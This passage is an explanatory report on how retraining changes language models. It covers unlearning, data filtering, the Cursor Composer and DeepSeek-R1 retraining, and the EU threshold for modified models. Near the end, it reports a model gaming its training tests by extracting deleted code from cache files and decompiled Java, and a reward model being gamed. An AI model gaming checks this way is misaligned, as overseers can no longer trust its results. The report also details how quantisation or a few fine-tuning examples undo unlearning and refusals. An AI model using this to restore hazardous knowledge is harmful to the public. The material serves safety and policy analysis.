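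The same model can tolerate wrong training answers better in some subjects than in others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70 percent of the training answers wrong, but deteriorated on graph problems once half were wrong. Llama deteriorated in maths and science once half the answers were wrong. It learned the wrong maths answers almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests that it was memorising them.

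Whether a small amount of training can add substantial capability therefore depends above all on the original model. The best candidates were pretrained on plenty of relevant material and sometimes solve the problems, but often fail for reasons that are easy to fix, such as stopping too soon or never stating an answer. Size also helps, since Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best scores.

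Much of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models, which fit this description unusually well in maths. Models that have already had a lot of reinforcement learning have less to gain from more of it, and Shao and colleagues found that nearly every reward barely improved such models. Most leading models now get this training before release, so a small amount of further reinforcement learning should improve them much less than the 2025 results suggest, unless it targets a task that the developer neglected.

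## Can knowledge or abilities be removed for good?

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model. A person may ask a company to delete their private data, or a publisher may object that a model reproduces its books. The most serious cases involve dual-use science, such as virology that helps people make vaccines but could also help them make weapons. A model trained to refuse questions about it still has the knowledge, and anyone with the weights can easily undo the refusals. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself, which they call unlearning. In finished models, unlearning mostly hides the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. Models that were never trained on the material usually take much longer to learn it than these models take to recover it.

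### How unlearning works

Ideally, removal would produce the model the developer would have got by training without the unwanted material. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that many methods with that name are designed to do something else, such as make certain outputs less likely or teach the model to refuse.

The most direct methods train the model against the material. Ordinary training makes a text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. This alone can wreck the model, so most methods also train on text that the model should keep. They minimise

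forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high when the model still reproduces the unwanted text, and the retain loss is high when it does badly on the text it should keep. α sets the weight of the retain loss.

Other methods disrupt the activations that carry the knowledge. One called RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to a random pattern, while the activations for harmless text change little. Circuit breaking rotates the activations for hazardous text so that they are at right angles to their old direction. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 4) might become (−4, 3), which has the same length but no component along the old direction. Later layers that respond to that direction then receive no signal.

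### Damage to harmless knowledge

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the Harry Potter novels and pages from a fan wiki, then tried to make it forget the novels but not the wiki. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched the correct text.

| Model | Reciting the novels | Reciting the novels after 4-bit rounding | Questions about the wiki |
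|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Four unlearning methods that protect the wiki | 0.0 to 13.0 | 17.9 to 75.6 | 33.7 to 58.6 |
| Two unlearning methods without protection | 0.0 | 0.0 to 7.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model kept all its knowledge of the wiki, so forgetting the novels did not have to damage that knowledge. The methods designed to protect it still lowered the wiki score by 8 to 33 points. In a similar test with BBC news articles, the score for articles the model was meant to remember fell from 55.2 to between 23.1 and 38.6.

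General exams may miss such losses. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls them over-forgetting and argues that existing benchmarks have too few questions close to the forgotten material to detect them.

### Why a low score can mislead

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used test of removal, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons but are not dangerous themselves. Successful unlearning should lower a model's score to about 25 percent, the same as guessing among four options, without changing its score on a general exam such as MMLU.

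A model can pass this test without losing any knowledge. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), steering lowered a model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and its MMLU score by less than a point. The knowledge was still in the weights, so switching off the steering would restore its scores.

Hidden knowledge can also resurface when someone asks the question differently, which Peleg and colleagues call under-forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, separates methods that only suppress a model's answers from those that weaken its internal representation of the material. It classifies most methods that train the model against the material as suppression only, and warns that partial recovery may be possible even after the representation has been weakened.

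### Recovery after rounding

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can accidentally undo unlearning. Zhang and colleagues found that, across the unlearning methods that protected other knowledge, models retained an average of 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantisation. The quantisation methods GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to simple rounding.

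This happens because unlearning that does little side damage changes each weight only slightly. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200 (real weights are far smaller, but only the proportions matter). The 4-bit levels are then 25 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to zero and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the levels are only about 1.6 apart, so the change remains. 8-bit rounding also made little difference in the experiments.

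The 83 percent probably overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model can answer some questions about Harry Potter without training on the novels. After rounding, the model retrained without them scored 24.1 on such questions, compared with 36.8 for the original. The recitation scores are better evidence, because three of the four protected methods scored between 66.0 and 75.6 after rounding, while the retrained model scored 13.6.

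Zhang and colleagues also made larger changes to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted text. This kept recitation at 16.4 or below after rounding, but one version cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

### Recovery after further training

Further training can bring suppressed knowledge back, even when the new text is unrelated to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The suppression quickly wore off. Those articles can hardly have taught the model specialist virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples was enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

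*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that the best removal methods withstand dozens of steps of deliberate retraining, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the figure at several hundred. Both amounts are tiny compared with the training that produced the model.

### Never teaching the material

A developer can instead remove the material from the training data before pretraining. This means training a new model rather than altering a finished one, but it shows how a model behaves when it really lacks the knowledge.

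O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, or 8 to 9 percent of all documents. A less strict version used a small neural network to keep some harmless documents that the term list had flagged in the second stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

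The researchers tested the models' knowledge with modified versions of the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original questions, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they showed the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

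The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text. That is more than ten times as much training as models protected by circuit breaking resisted. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not raise their biology scores.

The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, such as a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied text. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore still help with a dangerous task, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that its user could have searched for the same information directly.

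They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The training took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone able to do that could easily continue. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for removing propensities. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other research in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, but can learn the details of a virus only from the few documents that contain them.

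### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. If an article about crops has one sentence on vaccines, this method keeps the rest of the article. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

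The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal in biology, and no worse in unrelated subjects. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can control how a model responds on a subject it knows little about.

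The advantage was much smaller once the researchers tried to teach the models medicine. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. With every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training effort to catch up, though RMU weakened fastest as models grew.

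### Keeping the knowledge in one place

Filters make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one version of the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They tried confining the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network and deleting that part after training.

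Researchers trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. The researchers switched these weights off for some of the other articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero and measured how much biology text each model needed to match one trained on everything.

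| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after normal training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

The full training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology text (3.7 percent of 3.7 billion). The filtered models therefore needed about two-thirds of that amount, while the model that had "unlearned" biology needed about a tenth.

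Localisation also works well despite labelling errors. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. Training on the unlabelled Spanish text had mostly changed the reserved weights, because those weights already handled Spanish. The method's main drawback is that training needs about 5 to 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability.

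In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Their models have separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, without training two models. In models with up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. The missing knowledge was also about as hard to restore by retraining as it was after filtering, but the test used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with much more.

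### Does missing knowledge guarantee slow relearning?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing information about a task from a model does not guarantee that the model will resist being retrained to do it. In their example, a model with a single weight, a, receives x, which is either 1 or −1. It should return x, but it returns a × x. If a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. However, the loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then always returns the right answer.

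They then retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. A model can be stored as different sets of weights that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. After 293 training steps, the published filtered model got 58.5 percent of its training questions right, compared with 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. An equivalent version of the filtered model reached 69.3 percent. Although nothing had been removed from the unfiltered model, an equivalent version of it learned more slowly than the published filtered one.

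This is a serious objection to treating relearning speed as proof that knowledge is absent, but weaker evidence that filtering achieves nothing. A model can raise its score on training questions by memorising them. On new questions, the faster version of the filtered model scored 54.0 percent, below the unfiltered model's 60.0, though that gap is uncertain with only three runs of each. The test was also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering and unlearning can still be useful, but that neither guarantees resistance without some limit on how fast the model can learn.

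*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses that limit by examining whether a released model can stay useful while resisting new data that would teach it a forbidden ability.

### Is adding harder than removing?

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that adding skills or knowledge to a model is "much harder than removing it", but offer no evidence. Whether they are right depends on what counts as removal.

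Damaging an ability is easy. Deleting one weight can reduce some models to guessing, and gradient ascent without protection destroyed everything the Harry Potter model had learned about the wiki. Hiding an ability while sparing most others takes more care, but both hiding it and restoring it require few resources. If an ability were erased, the model would behave as if it had never learned that ability and would keep its other knowledge. None of the unlearning methods described above has reliably achieved this in a finished model. Developers have come closest by planning the removal before pretraining.

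The claim therefore holds for damage. It also holds for hiding when compared with teaching a whole new subject, which took tens of millions of tokens even in the small Wikipedia model. It fails for erasure, because a developer can teach a finished model new facts by training it on enough text but has no dependable way to remove old ones.

Improvements in reasoning achieved with little compute mostly made existing abilities more reliable, so they are not strong evidence that new abilities are easy to add. If bringing out a hidden ability does not count as adding one, then hiding an ability should not count as removing it. Adding and removing abilities are both hard by this strict standard, but both can be easy if only test scores count.

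On the scale used here, a substantial fall in scores on the targeted subject is usual after unlearning, and damage to related knowledge is conditional on the method. Neither rating is much evidence of what the model could do after someone else quantises or retrains it. A developer who publishes the weights of an "unlearned" model should assume that other people can recover the knowledge, unless tests after quantisation and substantial retraining suggest they can't.

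## What does heavy retraining change?

Most of the training runs described so far took minutes or hours. Some companies retrain a finished model for weeks and sell the result as a new product. They usually combine two methods. Continued pretraining resumes the original task of predicting the next token, mostly on text from one field or language. Large-scale reinforcement learning then scores a large model on millions of long attempts at hard tasks.

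The amount of retraining varies widely. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a version of Llama for Southeast Asian languages that had 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, and a Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, that had 7.5 trillion. DeepSeek used about twice as many tokens as MiniMax-M1 to train its V3 model from scratch. MiniMax-M1 then had three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, which cost about $530,000.

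### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for software engineering, without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Kimi employees discovered this by examining the model, and that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor had a commercial agreement to use Kimi K2.5.

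Cursor described the training in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor chose it after comparing three open models on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of many edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's own private code. Cursor ignored how well the models worked as coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change that so much that the starting score is a poor predictor of the final one.

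The continued pretraining used mostly code. Cursor used most of the computing power on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. To check that continued pretraining was worthwhile, it gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the higher its later rewards were.

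Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own editor, with the same tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching. When an attempt at a task was too long for the model to take in at once, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model learned to include what it would need later.

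Cursor also used rewards to shape the model's habits. During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one stage it used only the command line and neglected its other tools. Cursor says it adds rewards to correct such habits when they appear. It also penalised effort, using the formula

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, an attempt with x = 3 has a penalty of 2, one with x = 8 has a penalty of 4, and one with x = 15 has a penalty of 6. Each extra unit of effort costs less than the one before, so the model learns to be quick on easy tasks but can still persist with hard ones.

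### What the training added

Cursor tested both models in its own software and also listed Moonshot's published scores for Kimi K2.5.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor engineers' own work) | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs to public software) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

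The gain is 25 points on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, but on SWE-bench Multilingual it is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which score for Kimi K2.5 one uses. Part of the improvement probably comes from practice with Cursor's tools, which Kimi K2.5 had not had. The benchmarks also test different things. The typical CursorBench task needs changes to 181 lines of code and has a description of only 390 characters, while tasks in the SWE-bench family typically need changes to 7 to 10 lines and have much fuller descriptions. Cursor trained the model for vague requests and large changes, which may be another reason it improved more on CursorBench.

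The model's average score and its best score from several attempts both rose during reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new methods of solving problems. Yue and colleagues, however, had found that shorter training mostly made existing methods more reliable.

Cursor seems to have used more compute on Composer 2 than Moonshot used on Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. The Decoder, however, reports the same remark as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would be a different claim.

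In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it trained from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. On its product page, Cursor's *Composer*, the company says that 85 percent of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". That would be 5.7 times as much as went into the original model (85/15), and nearly twice as much as Cursor had added for Composer 2. Neither statement comes with a count of operations, and companies can count reinforcement learning in different ways, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts. (How these shares compare with legal thresholds comes later.)

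The extra training again improved performance. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 on Terminal-Bench and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On a harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2, compared with 52.2 for Composer 2. Composer 2.5 also ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article by DeepLearning.AI.

Retraining can also continue after release. Cursor says it uses people's interactions with Composer as rewards and releases an improved version several times a day. A customer who tests the model in the morning may be using slightly different weights by the afternoon.

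### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows that a large change can require less computing power than training the original model, although Composer 2 might suggest otherwise. The table combines the costs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) with those in DeepSeek's later paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both papers assume that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
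|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining, including extension to longer inputs | 2,783,000 | $5,566,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to $294,000, or 5.3 percent of the $5.576 million that V3 cost. The true cost was higher, because the table leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials of its methods on a smaller model with other chips. DeepSeek made both R1 and V3 from V3-Base, the version that had only been through pretraining, so R1 is not quite a retrained V3. V3's post-training was short, and R1's took about 29 times as many chip hours.

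DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base without showing it any worked solutions. Automatic checks rewarded correct answers to maths, programming and logic problems, and a second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between special markers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. That is less than three times as many as in the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, but DeepSeek's model had about 450 times as many weights and each attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its answers.

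The result, R1-Zero, was good at maths, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language. Next, it fine-tuned V3-Base on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. It finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

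| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | – | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

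On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and V3 solved 3.3, so R1 had not simply memorised the maths problems. The improvement was much smaller in software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because checking each attempt takes so long.

Heavy retraining therefore usually improves the targeted abilities substantially, but the compute required varies enormously. R1 doubled V3's score on AIME with about a twentieth of the original training compute. It needed so little partly because V3-Base had already learned from a great deal of maths and code, and V3's own short post-training had made little use of that learning.

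### Forgetting

Training on new material can damage older skills, which researchers call forgetting, because it adjusts the same weights and may include nothing that maintains those skills. Sanger seemed to describe an extreme case when he told Bloomberg that Composer 2 had trained only on code and "won't be able to write poems". This is doubtful if taken literally, because Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the added data as mostly code. Cursor has published only coding scores, which don't show how much the model's other skills declined.

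An average score can hide forgetting, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compares models question by question before and after training, in nearly 30 combinations of model and training method. It also corrects for guessing. Suppose a model knows none of the answers to 40 four-option questions, either before or after training. It will guess about 10 right each time, but mostly different ones. About 7.5 questions will seem forgotten and another 7.5 newly learned (40 × 0.25 × 0.75), although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

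The type of training matters too. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on tasks that the training did not target:

drop = (1/M) × Σ (accuracy before − accuracy after)

where M is the number of such tasks. Across several models and datasets, supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which are already close to what it would normally write, while supervised fine-tuning often uses text by someone else. (Whether anything predicts forgetting in advance is a question for later.)

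Reinforcement learning also commonly includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

If the reference is always the original model, the penalty discourages the model being trained from drifting far from it. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, at only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. R1-Zero's training had 26 such periods. The penalty limited how far the model moved within each period, but not overall.

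After training only on maths, code and logic problems, R1-Zero scored 12 points lower than V3-Base on following format instructions, but slightly higher on general knowledge. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 20.1 to 30.3, probably because it learned to make better use of facts it already had. The later stages of R1's training, which included writing and other everyday requests, more than made up for the loss in following instructions. R1 still scored slightly lower than V3 on the format instructions test and on a test of obscure facts in Chinese (63.7 against 68.0).

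Some losses from retraining appear only when people prompt the model as they usually would. DeepSeek found that including a few worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1's answers worse, although this helps many other models. A company that switched from an ordinary model to R1 and kept prompts that contain worked examples could therefore get worse answers, even though R1 is more capable.

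Whether heavy retraining causes substantial forgetting therefore appears to depend on the training data and method. Mixing general material into the training seems to prevent or repair much of the forgetting.

### Refusals after reasoning training

DeepSeek also published safety tests of V3 and R1, which share the same pretraining and so can be compared unusually directly. It wrote 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

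| Answers | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| Refused | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Unsafe, with jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Refused, with jailbreaks | 8.9% | 1.9% |

The difference was moderate on direct questions. Unsafe answers about illegal activities rose from 17.3 to 28.9 percent, and those about harm to people from 17.5 to 32.5 percent, while answers about discrimination hardly changed. (The paper's text says that R1 did "exceptionally well" on illegal activities, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) The difference was very large with jailbreaks. R1 neither refused nor gave a safe reply six times out of seven, and almost all of those answers were unsafe.

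Reasoning training is only one possible cause. The two models also had different safety training, and R1's included a reward based on 106,000 examples of safe and unsafe answers. R1 also shows its reasoning, which can contain harmful details even if the final answer does not. On HarmBench, a public safety test where higher scores are safer, V3 scored 67 and R1 scored 35. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning, R1's score rose to 58. Many of R1's failures on HarmBench were copyright cases, such as reciting song lyrics. On the five other public tests, the two models scored within about two points of each other.

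The gap was much smaller across 50 languages than in Chinese and English alone. DeepSeek translated its questions into these languages and gave each model a safety score out of 100. V3 scored 75.3 and R1 scored 74.2.

DeepSeek's own chat service adds a filter that searches conversations for risky keywords and has V3 review any that match. With the filter, R1's rate of unsafe answers fell to 8.5 percent on direct questions and 4.3 percent with jailbreaks. People who download R1 get the weights without the filter, so for them V3's safety results would have been a poor guide to R1's, especially with jailbreaks.

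One pair of models can't establish how often reasoning training weakens refusals. Whether the change is substantial probably depends on how much safety training accompanies the reasoning training and how people test the result.

Cursor's reports don't add to this evidence. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no results for refusals, misuse or dangerous abilities, for either Composer 2 or Kimi K2.5. Its only mention of refusals is a footnote about OpenAI's safety filters blocking a few Terminal-Bench tasks for two GPT models. Besides the coding benchmarks, the report lists tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, responds to interruptions, writes clean code, and avoids editing files when the user only asked a question. These are useful measures of propensity. Cursor also describes precautions during training, such as running the model's code in isolated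 environments and restricting its internet access, which protect other people from the training process but don't test the finished model.

### Cheating on harder tasks

Long training on agent tasks can also affect a model's honesty, because it gives the model many chances to learn that cheating earns rewards. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an example. As the model improved, it began to solve most of its training tasks, so Cursor generated harder ones and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a working program, asked the model to rebuild it, and used the program's own tests to check the result.

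The model found ways to recover the deleted code instead of writing it. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and extracted the definition of a missing function. In another, it converted compiled Java files back into source code to reconstruct part of a program. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring and cites them as a reason to take more care in large-scale training.

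These actions aren't dishonest in themselves, since an engineer might do the same with good intentions. The worry comes from Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that models which learned to cheat on real coding problems also became more deceptive. Cursor does not report how often Composer 2.5 cheated or whether it became less honest with users, and DeepSeek's safety tests did not measure honesty separately.

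DeepSeek encountered a different kind of reward hacking when it used another model to score how helpful R1's answers were. The scores kept rising during training while R1's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. So a rising reward is weak evidence of improvement unless scores on separate tests rise too.

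### How dangerous could an open model become?

Intensive retraining could also make an open model more dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested this by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the level of danger OpenAI calls "High". The retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do.

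The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached the High level in either field. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also had better training tools than most attackers would have, so the test was demanding. Retraining as heavy as Composer 2's might have achieved more, and training methods have improved since. The result also applies only to gpt-oss. The same retraining would start from a higher level with a stronger open model, so each new release needs its own test.

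## When do laws and company policies treat an altered model as new?

When one company heavily retrains another company's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, someone has to document the result and answer for its risks. The European Union has the most explicit rule for deciding who, based on how much computing power the alteration used. American laws set no such threshold for most alterations. AI companies write their own criteria for when an updated model needs new safety tests.

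### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most advanced models as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also assess and reduce dangers to public health, safety and society. It presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic).

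The Act's preamble says that people can modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a "downstream modifier" (someone other than the original provider who alters the model) becomes the provider of the altered model only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. The indicative sign of such a change is an alteration that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

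The Commission made the threshold relative so as to treat large and small models equally. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for altering it is 2.4 × 10²³. That corresponds to 5 trillion tokens of further training. A model ten times as large, trained on the same data, would have a threshold ten times as high, but each token would also cost ten times as much to process. The modifier would reach the threshold at 5 trillion tokens in either case.

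If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP. These substitute thresholds are usually stricter than the true ones. For the 8-billion-weight model above, the substitute is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of the true threshold, so a modifier near the threshold has good reason to ask the original provider how much compute the training used.

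The European Commission expects an alteration this large to change a model enough that regulators and companies building on the model will need new information about it. The alteration will probably also have used a lot of new data, which makes the rules on copyright and training summaries relevant. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider can't reasonably foresee how so much extra training by somebody else will change that risk.

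A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its alteration, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original was a model with systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the altered model is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of assessing and reducing risk.

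### Who crosses the line

The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications might currently meet the criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Cursor's Composer models, released in 2026, probably meet it. A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's compute accounts for more than a quarter of the final total. Cursor says it supplied about three quarters of the total for Composer 2 and 85 percent for Composer 2.5.

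Cursor could still argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model, though the argument looks weak. As an exception, the guidelines exclude a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, even if its training compute is high, and Cursor's co-founder did claim that Composer 2 can't write poems. But the model started from a general-purpose one, and writing software involves a good deal of ordinary language and reasoning.

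DeepSeek-R1 shows what the rule leaves out. If an outside company had done the same retraining, at about a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3's cost, it would have stayed well below the threshold despite the large changes in maths ability and safety. (Whether computing power predicts the size of a change is the next question.)

In principle, a smaller alteration could still count, because the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment of whether the change is significant, and treat compute only as a sign that it is. But according to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that removed a model's refusals with ten examples would therefore have little reason to expect the Commission to treat it as a provider, even if the model became much more dangerous.

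It can also be unclear who made the alteration. Many customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service and never hold the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases, which would favour treating the developer as the one who altered the model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, advises companies to divide the responsibilities by contract.

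### A developer's own changes

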